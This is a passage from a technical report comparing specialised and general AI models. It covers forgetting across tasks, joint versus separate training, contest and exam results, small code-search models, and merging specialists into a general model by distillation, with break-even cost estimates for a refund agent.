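Most of these tests involve a single answer. Agents that act over many steps can lose more of their ability on other tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one simulated environment at a time. Training on household chores raised its success rate on chores by 47 percentage points but cut its success rate on online shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. Training on shopping cut its success rate on chores from 25.8% to 10.8%.

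These losses don't harm a narrow system, because a shopping agent doesn't need to know how to put away dishes. They may even make it more reliably narrow. But they are a problem for a general agent, because its developer has to keep training it on old tasks while adding new ones.

The Meta team found some easy ways to reduce the damage. For example, adding irrelevant details to what the household agent saw raised its later shopping score from 15.2% to 23.8%, still well below its starting score. Beginning training with examples from several environments also helped preserve performance in those environments, but made the model forget more about an environment the examples left out. Training on an abstract box-pushing puzzle preserved other abilities better than training on the household simulation did, so realistic environments are not necessarily better for transfer.

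Tasks that use the same tools seem to share more of their training. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that cutting training from eight kinds of task to four did not lower the overall performance of agents that type commands to a computer, and found no significant loss on the kinds removed. *Gym-V* (2026), which covers visual tasks and games, reports that training on a broad set of tasks carried over to others, while training on a narrow set could hurt performance elsewhere because the model learned a default strategy that was wrong for other tasks. In games with many turns, training on the game itself mattered most.

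### Training on all the tasks at once

A developer can avoid much of the forgetting by mixing the tasks from the start. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all six Guru fields together, using the same 3,000 examples per field as the single-field models. The combined model matched or beat the single-field models on each field's tests. The researchers cautioned that interference might grow with more fields or more varied ones.

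Yang's team got a less uniform result with three fields. Compared with separate models, joint training raised logic from 88.1% to 95.4% and science from 38.3% to 40.0%, but lowered mathematics from 82.8% to 80.4%. Training on the fields one after another gave lower science and logic scores than joint training, and how much lower depended on the order. In the order science, mathematics, logic, the final model scored 27.0% on science and 63.8% on logic. In the reverse order, it scored 36.7% on science and 87.3% on logic.

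*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also compares five specialist models, trained separately on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, with one model trained on all five. Training the specialists took 15,779 GPU hours in total, while training the joint model took 10,051, or 64% as many. The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine tests and averaged 61.2% against the specialists' 60.2%. It was slightly worse on one science test and about two points worse on both coding tests.

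In the same experiment, training on the other four subjects barely improved tool use, which stayed at about 50%. Training on tool use alone raised it to 59.1%, and training on all five subjects together raised it to 60.7%. The other subjects seem to have helped only once the model had examples of using tools. The developer of a general agent would still need to buy training tasks for tool use, and would get a small additional improvement from training on the other subjects.

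If an hour of processor time costs $2, joint training saved about $11,500 of computing power, or $2,300 a task. That is small compared with the $60,000 cost of building a refund agent. The saving would matter more for much larger models and longer jobs.

Agents can also benefit from shared training. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one 27-billion-parameter model on software repair, command-line work and office automation. It had a higher average success rate than three separately trained specialists and needed fewer training updates in total. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a robot-control model trained on many tasks at once matched single-task experts in far fewer training steps.

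However, Zhang's team had to manage the mixture carefully. When they alternated between tasks instead of mixing them in every update, the model began to misuse its tools and its reward collapsed. After the first stage of training, the model also passed fewer tests on building new software features, a task outside the mixture. Its score fell from 37.9% to 28.6%, although the share of features it completed in full rose from 3% to 6%. Adding feature-building tasks in the second stage raised the test score to 39.9%. In that stage, the team also reserved 20% of the sampling for earlier tasks in most of the fields so that the model would not forget them, a step that a specialist does not need.

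### When joint training hurts

Several experiments favour separate training. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a jointly trained model did clearly worse than single-subject models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, with a smaller gap in code. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), models trained on mixed subjects consistently did worse than the best specialist in each subject, and changing the mix did not solve the problem.

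The usual explanation is conflicting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model's internal numbers, and if the gradients for two tasks oppose each other, a step that improves one task makes the other worse. For example, training on complaints might make replies longer, while training on refunds makes them shorter. The modular-gradient paper measured such conflicts between mathematics and chat.

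Lin's team found that comparing gradients at one moment misses some of the damage. The gradients for two tasks agreed in 9 of 16 trials, but some of these trials still showed substantial harm after the next update, because one update could partly undo the previous one. The team reduced this problem by giving one subject priority at each step and discouraging the model from reversing recent changes to its answers in that subject. Their method scored 5.7% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative they compared, so some interference comes from the training method and developers can fix it.

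Interference affects reward models as well as the systems they train. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained reward models to judge mathematics, code and safety, and a model trained on all three did worse than models trained on each separately. This result is the closest to narrow reward modelling, because it suggests that a developer gets better scores from a separate reward model for each field. It doesn't settle whether the agents should also be separate, since a general agent can train on refunds with one reward model and on contracts with another.

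The results probably conflict mainly because the experiments mixed different tasks. Mathematics, code and science have checkable answers and require similar reasoning, whereas the clearest losses involve chat or instruction following. But instruction following improved under joint training in *To Mix or To Merge*. Most of these language models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none of the experiments mixed close to ten thousand tasks. The results don't show how much adding a thousandth task to a leading general agent's training would help or harm its performance on the first.

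### When a separate system is worth building

Suppose a developer already has a general agent and is deciding whether refunds should have their own system. A separate system is worth building if

a − b ≤ N × (s + q)

Here a is the cost of the specialist, and b is what the developer saves by leaving refunds out of the general agent's training. N is the number of uses, s is the running cost saved per use, and q is the value per use of any quality improvement, negative if the specialist is worse.

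If training transfers well, the general agent needs little feedback on refunds, and b might be $10,000. With a at $60,000, s at one cent and no difference in quality, the specialist needs 5 million uses to recover its extra training cost. If training transfers poorly, the general agent needs almost as much feedback as the specialist, b might rise to $50,000, and 1 million uses are enough. If refund training also damages the agent's other skills and repairing them costs $20,000, b exceeds a, and the specialist is cheaper from the start.

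Cheaper adaptation has the same effect as weak transfer, but only if it lowers a by more than it lowers b. Cheap AI labels reduce both. Training a small model instead of a large one mainly reduces a, because the general agent's developer still has to run the large model through every practice case. Higher quality can matter even more. If the specialist handles one more case in a hundred correctly and each mistake costs $2, q is two cents, which is twice the assumed saving in running costs.

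A shop that only buys access to a general agent saves nothing if the agent's training leaves out refunds, so b is zero and the specialist needs 6 million uses to recover its cost. With 500,000 refund requests a year, the shop would take twelve years to reach that number. A supplier serving a hundred such shops would take about six weeks, if their refund policies were similar enough for one agent to handle them all.

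## Specialised and general systems on the same task

The break-even rule for a separate refund agent includes q, the value of any difference in quality between the specialist and a general agent. Developers rarely publish tests of refund agents, but specialised and general systems have attempted the same programming contests, mathematics olympiads, medical exams and code searches. In most of these comparisons, the specialist's lead lasted a year or less, and most of the successful specialists began as general models.

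### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised OpenAI system, o1-ioi, with a more general model, o3, on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the contest and tested o3 on the same problems later. The contest sets six problems worth 100 points each, gives partial credit for subtasks and allows 50 submissions per problem.

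OpenAI built o1-ioi by training its general reasoning model o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Its engineers then designed a procedure for the contest. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and ran them on test inputs it had also written. It grouped programs with identical outputs, ranked the groups partly with a learned scoring function, and submitted the top program from the top group.

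The system scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Fifty programs picked at random from the same pool would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added 57 points. On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, the extra training raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807, and the selection procedure raised it further to 2214. The hand-designed selection procedure therefore accounted for three-quarters of the gain.

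o3 reached 2724 on Codeforces and 395.64 points on the IOI problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, without that procedure. OpenAI drew 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. In training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and check its faster one against it, which did part of the same job.

The comparison was unequal because o3 was trained with far more reinforcement learning and OpenAI tested it after the contest. A specialised version of o3 might have done better still. But o1-ioi competed in September 2024 and OpenAI published o3's score in February 2025, so the specialised system was out of date within about five months.

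An ensemble of OpenAI's general models placed sixth against 330 human contestants at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, and OpenAI trained no special model for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). Another ensemble of its general models solved all 12 problems at that year's International Collegiate Programming Contest world finals, 11 of them with its first answer. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said the company had neither trained a model for the finals nor built a special procedure for choosing answers. Both accounts come from OpenAI.

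In 2026 a specialist achieved the best published result. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that NVIDIA trained for programming contests. The larger one attempted the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, unofficially but under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. NVIDIA used up to 760 processors at once, which would cost $38,000 for ten hours at an assumed $5 per processor-hour.

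It is hard to tell how much of that score came from specialised training. This table gives scores on the 2025 problems, with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | General | 66.0% |
| NVIDIA's large model, trained on GLM 5.2's solutions | Specialist | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | General | 55.3% |
| NVIDIA's large model, trained on V4 Flash's solutions | Specialist | 50.7% |
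| NVIDIA's small model, trained on V4 Flash's solutions | Specialist | 48.5% |
| NVIDIA's large model before this training | General | 45.5% |
| NVIDIA's small model before this training | General | 21.7% |

Each specialist improved on its starting point but stayed below the general model whose solutions it had learned from. On another set of contest problems, the two specialists trained on V4 Flash's solutions scored 2 and 5 percentage points higher than it. Most of the small model's improvement came from imitation, which raised its score to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning, graded by the contest's test cases, added 1.8 points.

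Scores rose much further when the model made many attempts. In each of five rounds, it wrote up to 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to write better ones. On the 2025 problems, this raised the small specialist's score from 291 points to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. General models can also benefit from such procedures. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar one to reach gold on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b, an open general model, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*.

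NVIDIA's 2026 result therefore doesn't show that a specialist beats the best general model under equal conditions, because GLM 5.2 might have scored as high with the same procedure and 760 processors. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that a workflow that takes general models through repeated sessions of solving and reviewing also passed the gold threshold at IOI 2026. But that threshold was only 361.12 points, so we can't tell much about how the two systems compare from the fact that both passed it.

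To get the highest possible score within the live run's time limit, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA chose a compressed version of the large model. It scored 6.6 percentage points lower per attempt but generated text 3.7 times as fast, and they expected the extra attempts to more than make up for the loss.

### Mathematics olympiads

Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which sets six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step, and learns from the proofs that pass. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that makes geometric deductions. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that together they scored 28 points, one below the gold threshold. People first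 had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some of the others took AlphaProof up to three days, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini with a reasoning mode called Deep Think scored 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit. However, it was not purely general. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google gave it a collection of good solutions, some hints on approaching IMO problems and extra training on theorem-proving data.

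OpenAI's experimental model also solved five of the six problems. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation rather than "narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). His colleague Jerry Tworek said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*). The models that customers could buy at the time did worse, scoring below 40% on the same problems in independent tests (*MathArena*, 2025).

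By 2026 the maths contest was too easy to separate the leading systems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores from the official graders. An investor claimed perfect scores for four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents had graded those. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives stronger evidence for one general model, Claude Fable 5, which completed the contest with two different sets of agent software. Three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits of its proofs.

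NVIDIA's specialised system did worse at the same contest. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how two olympiad specialists were trained from the general model Nemotron 3 Ultra and run together with it. The models proposed proofs, judged one another's work and revised the best attempts. The official graders gave the system 30 points, one above the gold threshold. The run took about 4,800 processor-hours, or $24,000 at an assumed $5 an hour, although the system had found all six submitted proofs after less than a third of that time.

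The specialised training may still have worked, because Nemotron may have been a weaker starting point than the models with perfect scores. But better agent software can produce a similar result without extra training. *AutoFyn Technical Report* found that the open general model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points with its developer's own agent software and 32.0 with AutoFyn. Different graders marked the NVIDIA and GLM proofs, so the two-point difference between their scores means little.

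Moshkov and colleagues' system is also the closest of these examples to narrow reward modelling, because one of its specialists learned from a model's scores for its proofs. During the contest, the system accepted a proof only if its specialists judged it complete and correct all 16 times. By its own scores, it would still have earned about 32 points. The excess over the official score came entirely from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. A separate panel of AI models made the same mistake, the kind of shared error that reward overoptimisation exploits, so more model judges would not necessarily have caught it.

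Specialised systems have kept a clearer advantage in formal proofs. Lean-Eval is a set of research-level theorems that systems have to prove in Lean. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* lists GPT-5.6 alone as solving 112 of 304 problems, compared with 156 for Seed-Prover and 246 for AxiomProver, two systems built for proving theorems. With the researchers' multi-session workflow, GPT-5.6 solved 251. Its five-problem lead over AxiomProver is small, and the researchers built the winning system themselves. The increase from 112 to 251 is more important, because it suggests that much of the specialised systems' advantage came from a better way of working through a long proof, which a general model can adopt without retraining.

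### Finance and medicine

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a financial model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. The company described the model in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two models on questions that require calculations from company reports. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and companies, but it never outperformed the best general model on harder financial reasoning.

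Google's Med-PaLM 2 led GPT-4 for a while on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google built it by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions and answers, and in May 2023 reported a score of 86.5%. GPT-4 had scored about 81%. In November, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% by changing only the prompts. They showed the model similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and chose the most common answer from several attempts with the answer options in different orders.

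In 2024 Google's next medical system, Med-Gemini, started from a newer general model and scored 91.1%, about 11 more correct answers than GPT-4 on a test of 1,273 questions. By the end of the year Nori's team had reported about 96% for o1-preview, a general reasoning model, without the elaborate prompts. On this test, specialised training twice gave Google a lead that lasted about half a year. Exam scores are a poor guide to work with patients, however, and a hospital might still prefer a specialised system for privacy or reliability.

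### Small specialists for code search

In all of these contests the highest score wins, but a business may accept a lower score from a system that is cheap and fast enough. One example is code search, in which a coding agent finds the parts of a large program it needs to change to fix a bug. A large general model uses many steps and a lot of text to do this.

Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScout*, trained small models to do only this part of the job. They took past bug fixes from public projects and recorded which files, modules and functions each fix had changed. The model received the bug report and the old code, searched with ordinary terminal commands, and submitted a list of places to change. The reward was the sum of three F1 scores, one for each level:

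F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the submitted places that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct places that the model found. If a fix changed two files and the model lists three, including both, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The grader needs neither human labels nor a learned reward model, because the old fixes already contain the answers.

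The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, on SWE-Bench Verified, the set of coding problems mentioned earlier.

| Model | Kind | Files | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | General | 43.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 62.9 | 24.0 |
| CodeScout-1.7B | Specialist | 55.5 | 28.2 |
| CodeScout-4B | Specialist | 68.5 | 36.8 |
| CodeScout-14B | Specialist | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5 | General | 78.2 | 54.8 |
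| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 82.0 | 61.8 |

The number in each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The 4-billion-parameter specialist beat a general model eight times its size after training on eight processors with only 1,600 bug reports. The smallest specialist first learned from the largest one's successful searches, because it could hardly do the task otherwise.

The large commercial models were still well ahead. GPT-5 and Claude may have seen some of the bug fixes in training, since the fixes are public, but they also led on two other test sets. Both models date from 2025, and the gap to today's best general models may be wider. At first they scored almost zero because they kept searching until they ran out of turns and never submitted an answer, but a reminder before the last turn fixed this. A company that tested a general model without the reminder could easily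 have concluded that it needed a specialised one.

Sutawika and colleagues also tested whether the search results helped other models fix bugs. With CodeScout-14B's suggestions, a general 4-billion-parameter model fixed 17.2% of the bugs instead of 13.4%, and read 17% less text. A stronger 30-billion-parameter coding model improved only from 45.2% to 46.0%, a difference of four bugs out of 500 that could be chance. Given the exact places to change, that model fixed 52.0%. Code search is therefore worth improving, but a specialist has to be very accurate before a strong coding model benefits much.

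The 30-billion-parameter model also read about 85,000 fewer tokens per bug. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that saves 8.5 cents, but running the search model costs part of that. If the net saving were five cents, a specialist that cost $60,000 to build would pay for itself after 1.2 million bugs. Few companies have that many, but a supplier of coding tools might.

Specialised models do even better at a simpler kind of code search, in which an embedding model turns each piece of text or code into a list of numbers and the search returns the closest matches. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) compared eleven embedding models. A code specialist with half a billion parameters reached 95.9% of the best open model's score at 7% of its size. The paper also reports that code specialists of this size deliver about 13 times as much quality per parameter as general models with 8 billion parameters. But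 the general models are 16 times as large, so the ratio implies that the specialists scored about a fifth lower on average. All the models did very badly on short keyword searches, and larger models did not solve the problem.

Developers can also train directly for speed. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter search agent trained with a reward that penalises additional turns. The researchers timed complete searches on a single graphics processor and on ordinary processors. These timings exclude indexing the code beforehand, which a company with fast-changing code would have to repeat.

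*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) concludes that, for whole coding jobs, small models can now do a meaningful share of routine work but cannot replace the largest models on the hardest tasks. It reports that several families of open models have improved rapidly and suggests that better training methods and data are the likely causes. If a small general model can do routine coding, a specialised system has to compete with both that model's price and the largest models' accuracy.

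There is less evidence for office work. One earlier example is a database-query system that matched GPT-4o. The other is start-ups' cheap models for jobs such as support tickets, but their low price does not show how well they work.

### Starting points, rewards and the length of a lead

Most of these specialists inherited their broad abilities from a general model, and few of them learned from a reward model.

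| Specialist | Starting point | Source of the specialised training signal |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | General model o1 | Reinforcement learning on programming problems |
| AlphaProof | Pre-trained language model | Lean's proof checker |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Trained from scratch | Artificial geometry problems |
| NVIDIA's small contest model | General Nemotron model | A general model's solutions, then program tests |
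| NVIDIA's olympiad models | General Nemotron model | A general model's proofs for one, a model judge for the other |
| BloombergGPT | Trained from scratch | Financial and general text |
| Med-PaLM 2 | General model PaLM 2 | Medical questions and answers |
| CodeScout-4B and 14B | General Qwen3 models | Past bug fixes |

o1-ioi used a learned scoring function to choose its submissions, but that is different from learning from its scores in training. OpenAI and Google describe reinforcement learning for o3 and Deep Think without specifying whether a learned model supplied any of the rewards. None of the specialists is known to have trained against a reward model built from people's preferences about its one task, which is what Hubinger's proposal describes. The comparisons are therefore only indirect evidence about narrow reward-modelled systems. Most of them also involve answers that a program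 or an exam key can check, and general models can train on those just as easily. A specialist's lead might last longer in work where the standard of quality is private to one company, but these experiments do not test that.

A developer can regain a lead by specialising a better general model, as Google did with Med-Gemini. NVIDIA gained 8.7 percentage points on the 2025 IOI problems just by having its large model learn from GLM 5.2 instead of V4 Flash. But the developer has to wait until someone builds a better general model.

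A specialist's cost is harder to recover when its lead over general systems is short. Suppose a specialised refund agent costs $60,000 to build. Compared with a general agent, it saves one cent per case in running costs and two cents by making fewer mistakes, so it pays for itself after 2 million cases. If a new general model matches its quality after six months and 500,000 cases, the specialist has recovered only $15,000. At one cent per case, recovering the rest takes another 4.5 million cases, and by then the general model may be cheaper to run as well.

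## How specialised models are merged into general ones

Several companies now build general models from specialists. They train each specialist with its own rewards, then train one model to do what all of them can do. If merging costs little and preserves most of the specialists' abilities, a company that has paid for many narrow rewards has already covered most of the cost of a general model.

### DeepSeek-V3.2, step by step

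*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a simple form of the method, in which DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from one of its R1 reasoning models to a general model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company did the same with several specialists a year later. It fine-tuned a separate copy of a single base model for each domain. The six specialised domains were mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding by agents and web search by agents, and DeepSeek also covered writing and general questions. DeepSeek then trained each specialist with large-scale reinforcement learning.

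Next, the specialists produced training data. For example, the mathematics specialist wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the search specialist carried out searches. DeepSeek trained one model on all this data. The company says models trained this way performed only slightly worse than the specialists.

In the last step, DeepSeek trained the single model with one round of reinforcement learning that lasted thousands of updates. The round combined reasoning, agent tasks and general requests to limit forgetting. Fixed rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and a model judge scored general requests against a rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek reports that this round effectively closed the remaining gap.

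The company Zhipu AI had published a similar method a few months earlier. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes three specialists (for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat) and a general model trained on millions of examples, many of them from the specialists. Zhipu AI removed wrong answers, failed tool use and replies that a reward model scored poorly. Dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest answers also improved mathematics and science results by 2% to 4%.

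### Learning from several teachers at once

A model trained on a specialist's recorded answers learns only from the situations that the specialist got into. If a refund specialist never opens the wrong order, its records contain no example of recovering from that mistake, so a model trained on them may fail to recover after making it.

On-policy distillation avoids this problem. The model in training, called the student, attempts a task itself. The developer passes the attempt to the specialist for that kind of task, called the teacher, which gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning with this method, gives the quantity that training reduces:

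L = w₁ × D(student ‖ teacher₁) + … + w_N × D(student ‖ teacher_N)

Each w is the weight the developer gives to one teacher, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single token it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers every possible token.

Suppose the reply so far is "Your refund has been", and the only plausible next words are "approved" and "declined". The student gives each a probability of 50%, while the refund teacher gives 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.51, and it falls to 0.04 if training moves the student to 80% and 20%. The teacher provides a training signal like this at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole reply one score.

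*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a version from the phone maker Xiaomi that needs less computation. It scores only the token the student chose, with a reward of log(q/p). In the example, "approved" gets 0.59 and "declined" gets −1.61. Xiaomi can also add an ordinary reward for getting the task right, which can push the student past its teacher's performance. DeepSeek found that using only the chosen token made training noisy and often unstable, so it compares the full set of more than 100,000 possible tokens. As a compromise, *Micius-Flash* (2026), which merges four specialists, keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

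The number of teachers has grown quickly. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports more than 40. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models trained with this method. Zhipu AI distils at the end of training to recover skills that the model lost in earlier stages (*GLM-5*, 2026), while NVIDIA distils partway through a series of single-domain stages (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training, so it is unclear how far they rely on merging.

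Xiaomi has since changed the order. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), it first trains the model with one large round of reinforcement learning on coding, office, visual and cybersecurity tasks together. Distillation from teacher models then adds skills for which it is hard to design a reliable reward, such as developing long games and scientific research. Some of these teachers learned from artificial demonstrations instead of rewards. Developers often build a general model by merging specialists, but they can also train much of it jointly.

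The specialists in these projects are also broader than the ones in Hubinger's proposal (one covers all of mathematics), and few seem to have learned from a reward model built on human preferences. DeepSeek dropped such reward models for DeepSeek-V4, even for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained scores attempts against rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its ability to judge at the same time, with few human labels. But distillation needs only the teacher's outputs or probabilities, so it should work in much the same way for a specialist trained on a conventional reward model.

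### How much of each specialist's skill survives

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Xiaomi and Peking University compared their own method of merging specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software repair with several others. All the models started from the same fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement over that model the general model achieved, so 100% means it matched the specialist.

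| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software repair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from all three | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Joint reinforcement learning, no specialists | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' changes to the model's weights | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Training on the specialists' recorded answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| One domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
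| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

Distillation did best overall and was not weak in any subject. Its lead over joint training is modest, and in mathematics the two are too close to tell which is better. Training on recorded answers, the closest to DeepSeek-V3.2's method, recovered only 65% of the improvement in software repair. DeepSeek followed it with more reinforcement learning, which Ma and colleagues did not do, so the two results may be compatible. They suggest that this final round of reinforcement learning matters more for long agent tasks than for single answers.

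Results for a much larger model, MiMo-V2-Flash, are less consistent. The table shows its scores before distillation, the best teacher's scores, and its scores after distillation.

| Test | Before | Best teacher | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (HMMT) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Customer service with tools (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
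| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

The merged model slightly outperformed its teachers in mathematics, programming and customer service, the closest of these to refunds. But in web research it improved only about a third as much as its teacher had. That teacher was the only one tested that had learned by fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues found that distillation is much more stable when the teachers and the student come from the same starting model and still behave similarly. The web research teacher's behaviour may have become too different from the student's, but Xiaomi did not test that explanation.

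Creative writing got worse even though the model was its own teacher for that skill. Model judges can check stories only loosely, and training on mathematics and code may have changed the model's style.

Some losses come from how training is divided among domains. *Open-MOPD* (2026) merged specialists into a 3-billion-parameter model and found large differences between domains, even when every prompt went to the right teacher. One reason is that longer answers contain more tokens, so they take up more of the training. If a coding answer has 10,000 tokens and a refund reply has 200, a dataset with equal numbers of each gives refunds only about 2% of the training. A developer can correct this by rebalancing the data. Cases that belong to two teachers, such as a refund request that turns into a contract dispute, are harder to handle because most developers assign each prompt to a single teacher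 by its subject.

### What merging costs

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student matched its teachers after about 25,000 practice attempts in instruction following and 30,000 in software repair. Joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 attempts in each domain to come close to them. The teachers added almost no time, because they checked finished attempts while the student worked on new ones.

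These numbers can be used to estimate roughly what it would cost to add refunds to a general model. At the GPT-4o prices used earlier, one attempt at a refund case costs about 6 cents, so 30,000 attempts cost $1,800. In Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the computing cost. If distillation has a similar breakdown, adding refunds would cost about $4,100 in total, or 7% of the $60,000 that the refund specialist cost to build. For a hundred similar tasks, merging would cost about $410,000, on top of $6 million for the specialists.

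Staff and testing would add to this, and long jobs cost much more. Xiaomi's practice attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, compared with about 21,000 for the refund case. DeepSeek also had to build software to store its teacher models, some potentially with trillions of parameters, and load each one only when needed.

Merging is cheap only if a developer already has the specialist models. Otherwise, it must first pay to train them, and joint training may cost less overall, as it did in *To Mix or To Merge*. Xiaomi's joint round for MiMo-V2.6 cost $2.6 million for the large version and $0.9 million for the small one. Developers may still prefer specialists because separate teams can train them in parallel, with different settings for each, and a failure in one does not delay the others.

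Nobody has published a merger of hundreds of specialists. In most published mergers, the specialist teachers and the student start from the same model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training system can handle teachers with different designs, but they may not teach equally well. A company with a hundred small specialists, built from several base models over the years, should expect a more expensive merger and a worse result.

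### A company with only one specialist

Suppose the online shop has trained a refund agent from an open general model but has no other specialists. It could use the refund agent as the teacher for refunds and the original model as the teacher for all other requests. Xiaomi did something similar with MiMo-V2-Flash, using the model as its own teacher for skills where no specialist was better. The model's scores on two broad tests of knowledge and science changed by less than one point, but its creative writing got worse.

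The shop would end up with the open model, but better at handling refunds. That might be convenient, but it could get nearly the same result by running the two models side by side. To build a general model that others would pay for, the shop would need rewards or specialists in many fields where the open model is weak.

A small company could borrow some skills from general models it did not build. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a way of learning from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 using only the text of their solutions, without access to their weights, probabilities or hidden reasoning. But the company cannot get token-by-token corrections this way, and it can learn only what those models already do well. Merging therefore gives the greatest advantage to large companies that have already paid for rewards in many fields.

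### From a general model to a small specialist

Distillation can also turn a general model into specialised ones. *GLiDE* (2026) starts with Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, and trains it on about 6,400 examples in which its reasoning led to the right answer. This model and other teachers then train a fast model that scores the possible decisions in one pass, without writing out its reasoning. A shop could use such a model to approve or decline refunds. Xiaomi has distilled MiMo-V2.6 into a 9-billion-parameter model, which other developers can train further on their own tasks. A company can therefore merge its specialists into a general model, then distil small, cheap specialists from it for its most common jobs.

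### The price of keeping specialists separate

A developer with a hundred specialists could leave them unmerged to keep each one confined to its own task. At the prices above, this would save perhaps $410,000 in computing, but the developer would give up a model that could handle all hundred tasks and would have to keep a hundred sets of weights available instead of one. Its next specialists might also be worse without a merged model to start from. Ma and colleagues found that repeated rounds help, with the merged model used as the starting point for new specialists, which then teach the next merged model.

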